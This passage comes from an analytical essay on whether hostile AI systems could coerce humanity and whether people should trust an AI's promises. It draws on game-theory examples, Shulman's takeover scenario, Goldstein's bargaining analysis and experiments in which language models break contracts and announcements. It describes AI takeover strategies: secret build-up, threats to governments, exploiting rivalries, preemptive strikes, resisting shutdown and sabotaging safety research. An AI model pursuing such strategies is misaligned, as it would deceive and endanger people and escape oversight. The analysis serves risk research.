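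People could control what an AI is able to do instead of reading its mind. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must prove mathematically that each action respects a contract. A simple program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI books a family's holiday. It can't exceed the budget or send a passport to anyone but the consulate, and it gets the €300 held in escrow once it proves that the bookings and visa are complete. The family doesn't need to trust the AI, because the guarantee holds even if the AI tries to cheat.

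The guarantee holds only if the AI must go through the checker to reach anything the contract protects. A travel agent's AI can meet this condition because it can access the passport only through the checker. A coercer with a hidden weapon can already bypass any checker, and would have to give up that ability before the contract could protect anyone.

Current AI agents are also unreliable at keeping promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models in simulated workplace chats dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even if they had not made the promise to that person. A clear rule about who could release them from a promise reduced the problem.

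### Keeping something the coercer needs

A target can also protect itself by holding on to something the coercer will want later and can't take by force. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that people could be in this position even against an AI far stronger than they are. In the model, a superintelligence cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. It can steal the zinc people have, but not zinc they haven't yet produced.

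In one version, a single superintelligence rules over people who can't escape. If it is patient, it takes a share of their zinc every year instead of seizing everything, like the patient coercer that keeps its target in business. Thompson thinks a machine that doesn't age would be patient enough for this, and might bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would produce more. This would protect people from ruin, but they would still face new demands every year.

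In the harshest version, the superintelligence deals with people only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. People first choose whether to produce a surplus or only enough to live on. If they produce a surplus, the superintelligence steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, it can steal that, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose stealing the little they have is worth 10 to it, ignoring them 30, and buying the zinc 60 after the price. Because the zinc arrives later, it pays in advance if it values later goods at least half as much as present ones. People therefore refuse to produce a surplus until it pays.

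Paying in advance solves the superintelligence's commitment problem, because people no longer have to trust it to pay later, but it now has to trust them to do the work. Thompson concludes that people would always deliver, since otherwise the superintelligence would take what little they had. But the model leaves out what people would gain by not doing the work. If that gain were larger than what they would lose in a raid, they would keep the payment and produce nothing, and a superintelligence that foresaw this would not pay.

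The model also treats humanity as a single player, but in reality each producer might be tempted to make a surplus and hide it or sell it privately. More importantly, the superintelligence in the model can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it can't threaten to hurt them unless they work. A coercer with that option could break the strike. Thompson discusses forced labour separately, and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and heal its slaves because they would then produce more. That may be true, but people could no longer protect their freedom by withholding production.

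The model depends most on the assumption that the superintelligence values what people make. Thompson defends this with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence could produce zinc more efficiently than people, it might do better to spend its time designing tiny machines and leave the zinc to people. This would give it a reason to trade as long as its time was scarce, but the reason would weaken if it could easily build more machines to do the work. And even if people's work were useful to it, the land and energy they used might be worth more to it.

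In the example, ignoring people was worth 30 to the superintelligence, but that value rises as it learns to produce for itself. At 54, the superintelligence pays in advance only if it values later goods at 90 percent or more of present ones. At 60, it has no reason to pay, however patient it is. *Against Coercion* (2026) mentions a more extreme possibility from the AI safety literature, in which a superintelligence replaces human civilisation with a digital copy that supplies whatever it needed from people.

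Thompson discusses a self-sufficient superintelligence only briefly, arguing that it would have little reason to steal and that people harmed as a side effect of its activities might be able to pay it to stop. But a superintelligence that needed nothing from people would be hard to pay, and someone would have to enforce the bargain. Withholding production is therefore most useful while an AI is already dangerous but still depends on human work.

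### Contract and property rights for AIs

The law could make such dependence last longer by giving AIs more to gain from trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that without legal change, humans and advanced AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. The law gives an AI no property to protect and no way to hold people to a deal. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, so that humans and AIs could make many small trades that benefit both. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and states already have such rights.

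This proposal combines several of the devices coercers can use. Courts act as a third party, small exchanges limit the gain from any one betrayal, and the AI's property gives it something to lose. The proposal would also make human promises more believable, since an AI could sue a developer that failed to pay it.

A common objection to AI rights is that they might make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and legal systems have ways of balancing them, so the law could allow a shutdown under proper procedures. But an AI that expected the decision to go against it would still have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

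The main objection is that a superintelligence might accept the rights while it was weak and break the agreement once it was strong. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players can sustain cooperation because one who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if each round is worth at least half as much to the player as the one before. But if the first betrayal leaves the other side permanently helpless, the betrayer can take 5 in every round, which is better than 3 however patient the betrayer is. Courts don't solve this unless they can enforce a judgment against the AI.

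*Against Coercion*, which also proposes rights for AIs, replies that a superintelligence would need the agreement for protection from other AIs as well as from people. This is plausible if several AIs have similar power and each would treat an attack on people as a warning that the attacker may break its other promises. The agreement protects people much less if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs can make a reliable agreement that excludes people.

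## Whether people would yield to an AI they distrust

An AI with open-ended aims and a persistent weapon would struggle to convince people that giving way would end its threat. One might conclude that it could not coerce them at all. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI that threatens mass harm needs people to comply for a time, because it cannot yet keep itself running without them.
2. People comply only if complying looks better than defiance.
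3. An AI with open-ended aims and a persistent weapon cannot make complying look better.

If all of these are true, the coercion fails and people's distrust protects them.

### How long an AI would need people

Computers need electricity and spare parts, and people still run the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. An AI that killed most of humanity now would soon stop working.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of his podcast, Patel asked Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, how an AI might take over. Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five. He expected a hostile AI to be most vulnerable early on, when it would depend on large data centres that people could find and destroy. The AI would stop depending on them once it had a "seed", automated facilities that could rebuild an industrial economy without human workers.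 With current technology a seed would have to be very large, because making advanced chips takes huge supply chains. The AI would therefore first have to invent more flexible ways of manufacturing. After that, Shulman saw nothing to stop it from using weapons of mass destruction on everyone else.

A self-sufficient AI would need nothing from people, so it would have no use for a believable promise and would lose nothing by breaking one. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the hope that AI will keep depending on what people supply, which would preserve people's bargaining power. The paper notes that this hope could fail if energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people to make more AI could then be advantageous. Withholding production, as people do in Thompson's model, would then give them no leverage.

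Dependence on people also affects the threat, since an AI that needs human workers would hurt itself by killing them. People might see a 50 percent chance of harm if they defy a dependent AI and a 10 percent chance if they comply. If the concession is a loss of 30 and the harm a loss of 1,000, they lose 130 on average by complying and 500 by defying. Once the AI is self-sufficient, the chance of harm might be 95 percent if they defy and 93 percent if they comply. They would then lose 960 on average by complying and 950 by defying. In this example, people have good reason to comply while the AI needs them and no reason afterwards. The argument from distrust is therefore weakest while the AI needs compliance.

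The AI may also need very little from most people. In Shulman's scenario, it demands that they not interfere while it builds robots and factories. That demand is closer to deterrence than to compellence, and a deterrer can keep its promise by doing nothing.

An AI might not need to threaten anyone. If people hadn't noticed that they had lost control of their AI systems, they might build the robots and factories it needed themselves. Shulman expected a takeover to begin in secret if possible. Threats would suit an AI that had to act early, perhaps because it feared discovery or expected a newer model to replace it.

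### Accepting a promise nobody can check

Patel objected that governments would rather lose most of their population than lose all power to an AI, since they would know it was aiming for a takeover. Shulman replied that the alternative was "certain death now". By accepting the AI's demands, people could go on living and perhaps catch up with it. They couldn't know whether its promise of good treatment was true, but it might be. He suggested the AI could argue that treating people well "wouldn't be that costly". Shulman didn't think such a threat would be enough to take over the world, but thought it could hold off many countermeasures.

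The formula for the mugger's victim, q < p − c/H, supports Shulman when the demand is small. If the concession costs 30, the chance of harm after defiance is 0.9 and the harm is 1,000, people should yield whenever q, the chance of harm after compliance, is below 0.87. If they thought the AI was 85 percent likely to kill them anyway, they would expect to lose 880 by complying and 900 by defying.

If the AI instead demands that people surrender control, which they value at 800, the formula implies that they should yield only if q is below 0.1. That limit is too strict if the harm is everyone's death, because the formula counts the loss of control even for people who die. Without that double counting, people who comply lose 800 if the AI keeps its word and 1,000 if it doesn't, and the limit on q rises to 0.5. The limit for the small demand rises only slightly, to about 0.9. A government that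 saw a 70 percent chance of betrayal should therefore refuse to surrender control but agree to a delay.

A delay also gives people a chance to find the weapon, build a defence or catch up with the AI. Surrender could be permanent. Shulman thought an AI in control of a country could monitor everyone through phones and cameras and crush any rebellion.

The AI could get a delay even from people who were sure it was lying. Say they expect it to attack unless they find a defence first, and they think they have a 20 percent chance of finding one. Then q is 0.8, and they should grant the delay. They should refuse only if the chance of finding a defence is below about 13 percent. They would comply because they hope to use the time to find a defence, so the AI doesn't need them to believe its promise.

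The AI gains time too. If it will be self-sufficient in two years and people need five to build a defence, the delay lets them live two more years but doesn't improve their chance of surviving. Even so, a government could decide each month that refusing another month's delay isn't worth a catastrophe, and keep granting delays until the AI no longer needs its permission. The target in Fearon's model gives up its land piece by piece in much the same way.

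An AI could also give people evidence that surrendering would protect them, at least for the moment. Shulman described an attack that would visibly harm those who resisted and spare those who surrendered. Such an attack would not be evidence that those who surrendered would be safe later.

Targets have yielded before to coercers they had little trust in, as Iran did in 2003. But Iran did not face a threat to humanity's survival, so its case is only a rough guide to whether people would yield to an AI they distrust.

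Distrust alone is therefore far from enough to show that such an AI can't make complying look better than refusing. In the example, people should refuse the small demand only if they think complying lowers the chance of harm by less than three percentage points, and nobody could estimate the chances that precisely.

### Why a bargain with an AI might not last

Goldstein (2025) applied Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between AIs and people in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* He argued that deals between them would be unusually fragile, partly because the balance of power would shift. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. Progress could speed up further if AIs improved themselves. As in Powell's model, people therefore couldn't count on an AI to respect terms it had accepted when it was weaker.

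The two sides would probably also negotiate over things that shift power, such as letting the AI improve itself, which would strengthen it, or having it accept an off-switch, which would weaken it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement shifts power a little. Granting an AI's demand for time would also shift power if the AI used that time to grow stronger.

People may also disbelieve the threat. Goldstein expects many of them to assume that AIs will always be docile, and to overestimate their own chance of winning a conflict. They might then defy an AI whose promise they would have accepted had they believed its threat.

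His other concern about commitment is a lack of focal points. Schelling used this term for obvious solutions that each side expects the other to choose, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to limit the war, but limiting it is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

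Focal points can provide that confidence, and they work best when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own cities. Its data centres might also be in human cities, so it would be hard to attack one without harming the other.

Goldstein writes about limits on war, but a coercer's demands also need an obvious stopping point. A demand for more time lacks the natural limit that a demand for an island has. He suggests creating new limits, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, whose borders both sides could recognise. He also recommends capping increases in AI capabilities to prevent sudden power shifts.

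The analysis covers only AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks that much weaker systems would pose little risk, and that bargaining models don't apply to much stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. He compares them to people stepping on anthills. Even when an AI's power is close to that of humans, a fragile bargain doesn't always lead to war, because people facing a well-armed AI might give way, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938.

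### Whether an AI would keep its word

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. People would let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to use a large share of the universe's resources to build a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break the promise. They think people sometimes keep their word at a loss because evolution could more easily produce a dislike of cheating than an ability to calculate when a reputation was worth protecting. They doubt AI training would produce the same dislike, and a superintelligence would have no punishment to fear. They point out that European settlers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

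Even if some AIs did bind themselves, people couldn't tell which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to someone buying a used car from a dealer who knows whether it works. If the car costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works but nothing if it's broken, buying it makes sense only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of working. A dealer who can spot gullible buyers will sell them the broken cars. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that buyers don't improve their chances by convincing themselves they have no choice.

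But a buyer with no good alternative may sensibly accept worse odds. If walking away costs $5,000, the purchase makes sense at any chance above 30 percent. The target of a threat also has no good alternative, so it may accept a promise it would reject if it were free to leave.

Training might also make an AI reluctant to break a promise, even when it would gain by doing so. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people keeping deals and condemning those who break them, and developers then train the models to be honest. Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they expect the habit to fail in a superintelligence. They note that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

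A simple model of choice shows how both views could be right. Say that habit alone would make an AI about 20 times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. The natural logarithm of those odds is about 3. Let g be what the AI would gain by breaking the promise, and b how strongly it pursues its goals. The logarithm of the odds that it keeps its word is then

3 − bg.

If g is 0.8 and b is 1, the AI keeps its promise about 90 percent of the time. If b rises to 5, the AI keeps it only about 27 percent of the time, although the habit is as strong as before. A larger gain also makes the AI less likely to keep its promise, so an AI that reliably kept small promises might still break one when control of the world was at stake.

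Some deals depend less on an AI's word. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research suggests asking an AI that is no longer in use to point out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research, in return for a promise of resources later. People could check the evidence straight away, so the AI would have to do most of the trusting. But people can't check in advance whether a coercer will keep its promise to leave them alone.

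### What language models do with promises

Some recent experiments test whether language models keep their word when they could gain by breaking it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol carry out 180 catering contracts as either customer or supplier. The models could break a promise after receiving what they wanted. The other party was sometimes a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

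Against this cooperative partner, the models broke their contracts in 16 to 90 percent of games. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer. It kept the contract in most weeks but typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a program designed to keep its contracts. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet.

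The researchers had told the models to maximise their own payoff, so the results are more relevant to an AI with its own aims than to an ordinary assistant. When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or gave them incentives such as the prospect of future dealings, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. The models could clearly keep their word, but a coercer acting against people's wishes might ignore such an instruction and expect no future dealings.

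Incentives also mattered in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of five AI players played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. When all five players used the same model, they broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort, but it broke 61.9 percent in a game where one player had to accept a loss to save the group from a larger one.

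Where broken announcements were most common, the private plan had already described the deception more than 90 percent of the time. But some broken announcements help the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama-4-Maverick usually announced that it would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found similar behaviour in single-round games. Nine models departed from a public announcement in 56.6 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence about promise-keeping because the researchers wrote the announcements themselves.

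A good record can also become misleading when the stakes rise. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On average, the models' actions matched their stated intentions about 70 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched 84 percent of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of them were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent who trusted its early record would have expected much less aggression. The models were playing a game that one side had to win, so they may behave differently outside it.

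These experiments give people little reason to rely on an AI's promise when the AI would gain a great deal by breaking it. They don't show that every AI would break such a promise, and none of them tested an AI with power over the people it was dealing with.

### When only some people yield

An AI may not need all of humanity to yield. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that countries behind in the AI race might give a lot for advanced technology, especially if they thought a rival would accept the offer instead. The AI could also threaten leaders personally, and a leader who expects to die that day may accept terms that most citizens would reject.

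Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spanish were heavily outnumbered, but local groups that resented Aztec rule joined them and supplied most of the troops. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. The conquest shows how a small force can exploit divisions among its opponents, but it is weaker evidence that people will help a coercer they distrust, because the allies may not have foreseen how the Spanish would treat them.

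A government may accept an offer that it considers disastrous if it expects others to accept. Suppose an AI makes the same offer to ten governments. If any of them accepts, there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. If all refuse, the chance is 10 percent. A government that refuses while another accepts also loses 100 by falling behind.

A government that accepts therefore loses 400 on average. If it refuses, it loses 100 if all the others refuse and 500 if any of them accepts. It should refuse only if the chance that all nine others will refuse is above 25 percent. If each is 80 percent likely to refuse, independently of the rest, that chance is about 13 percent, and the government should accept. If each is 90 percent likely to refuse, the chance is 39 percent, and it should refuse.

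The governments could avoid this outcome by agreeing in advance to punish any country that accepts. A penalty above 100 would make refusing the better choice whatever the others did. But the governments would have to be willing to impose it on a country that now had a powerful AI on its side.

There may also be several hostile AIs. If one promised to leave people alone, it couldn't guarantee that the others would do the same, just as the ransomware group LockBit couldn't control all its affiliates. People would then have less reason to yield in exchange for its promise.

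### Attacking before it is too late

People who don't trust an AI enough to comply may attack it instead of waiting for it to carry out its threat. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of disabling it and will suffer the full harm of 1,000 if they fail. Their average harm from attacking is then 400. Granting a delay that does them a harm of 30 is better only if q is below 0.37, compared with 0.87 when their only alternative was to refuse and wait. An AI with vulnerable data centres may therefore find it much harder to coerce people than in the earlier example.

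The AI can make a similar calculation. As Goldstein notes, the side growing stronger may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. Suppose the AI would lose 100 if people disabled it and 40 if it struck first, because it still needs human workers. Suppose it also thinks an attack by people would succeed 60 percent of the time. If it thinks an attack is 50 percent likely, its expected loss from waiting is 30, so it waits. If the likelihood rises to 70 percent, the expected loss is 42, so it strikes. The AI loses less by striking first as it comes to need people less. If that loss falls to 20, it should strike once the chance of an attack is above one third.

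Each side could therefore attack out of fear even if both would prefer a settlement. An AI that expected people to react this way would have a strong reason to stay hidden, since a threat would reveal its hostility. Distrust might then prevent open coercion without making people safer.

AI advisers might make escalation more likely. In Payne's simulations, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models could choose from eight ways of giving ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but in 329 turns they never chose any of them. A government that relied on such a model in a crisis might get advice biased against yielding. But the models were playing against each other, and the simulations can't show how human leaders would respond to a real threat.

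People can act on their distrust more safely before an AI has a weapon with which to punish them for refusing. Shulman thought the main benefit of a centralised chip supply chain was that it gave governments a chance to restrict unsafe development in advance.
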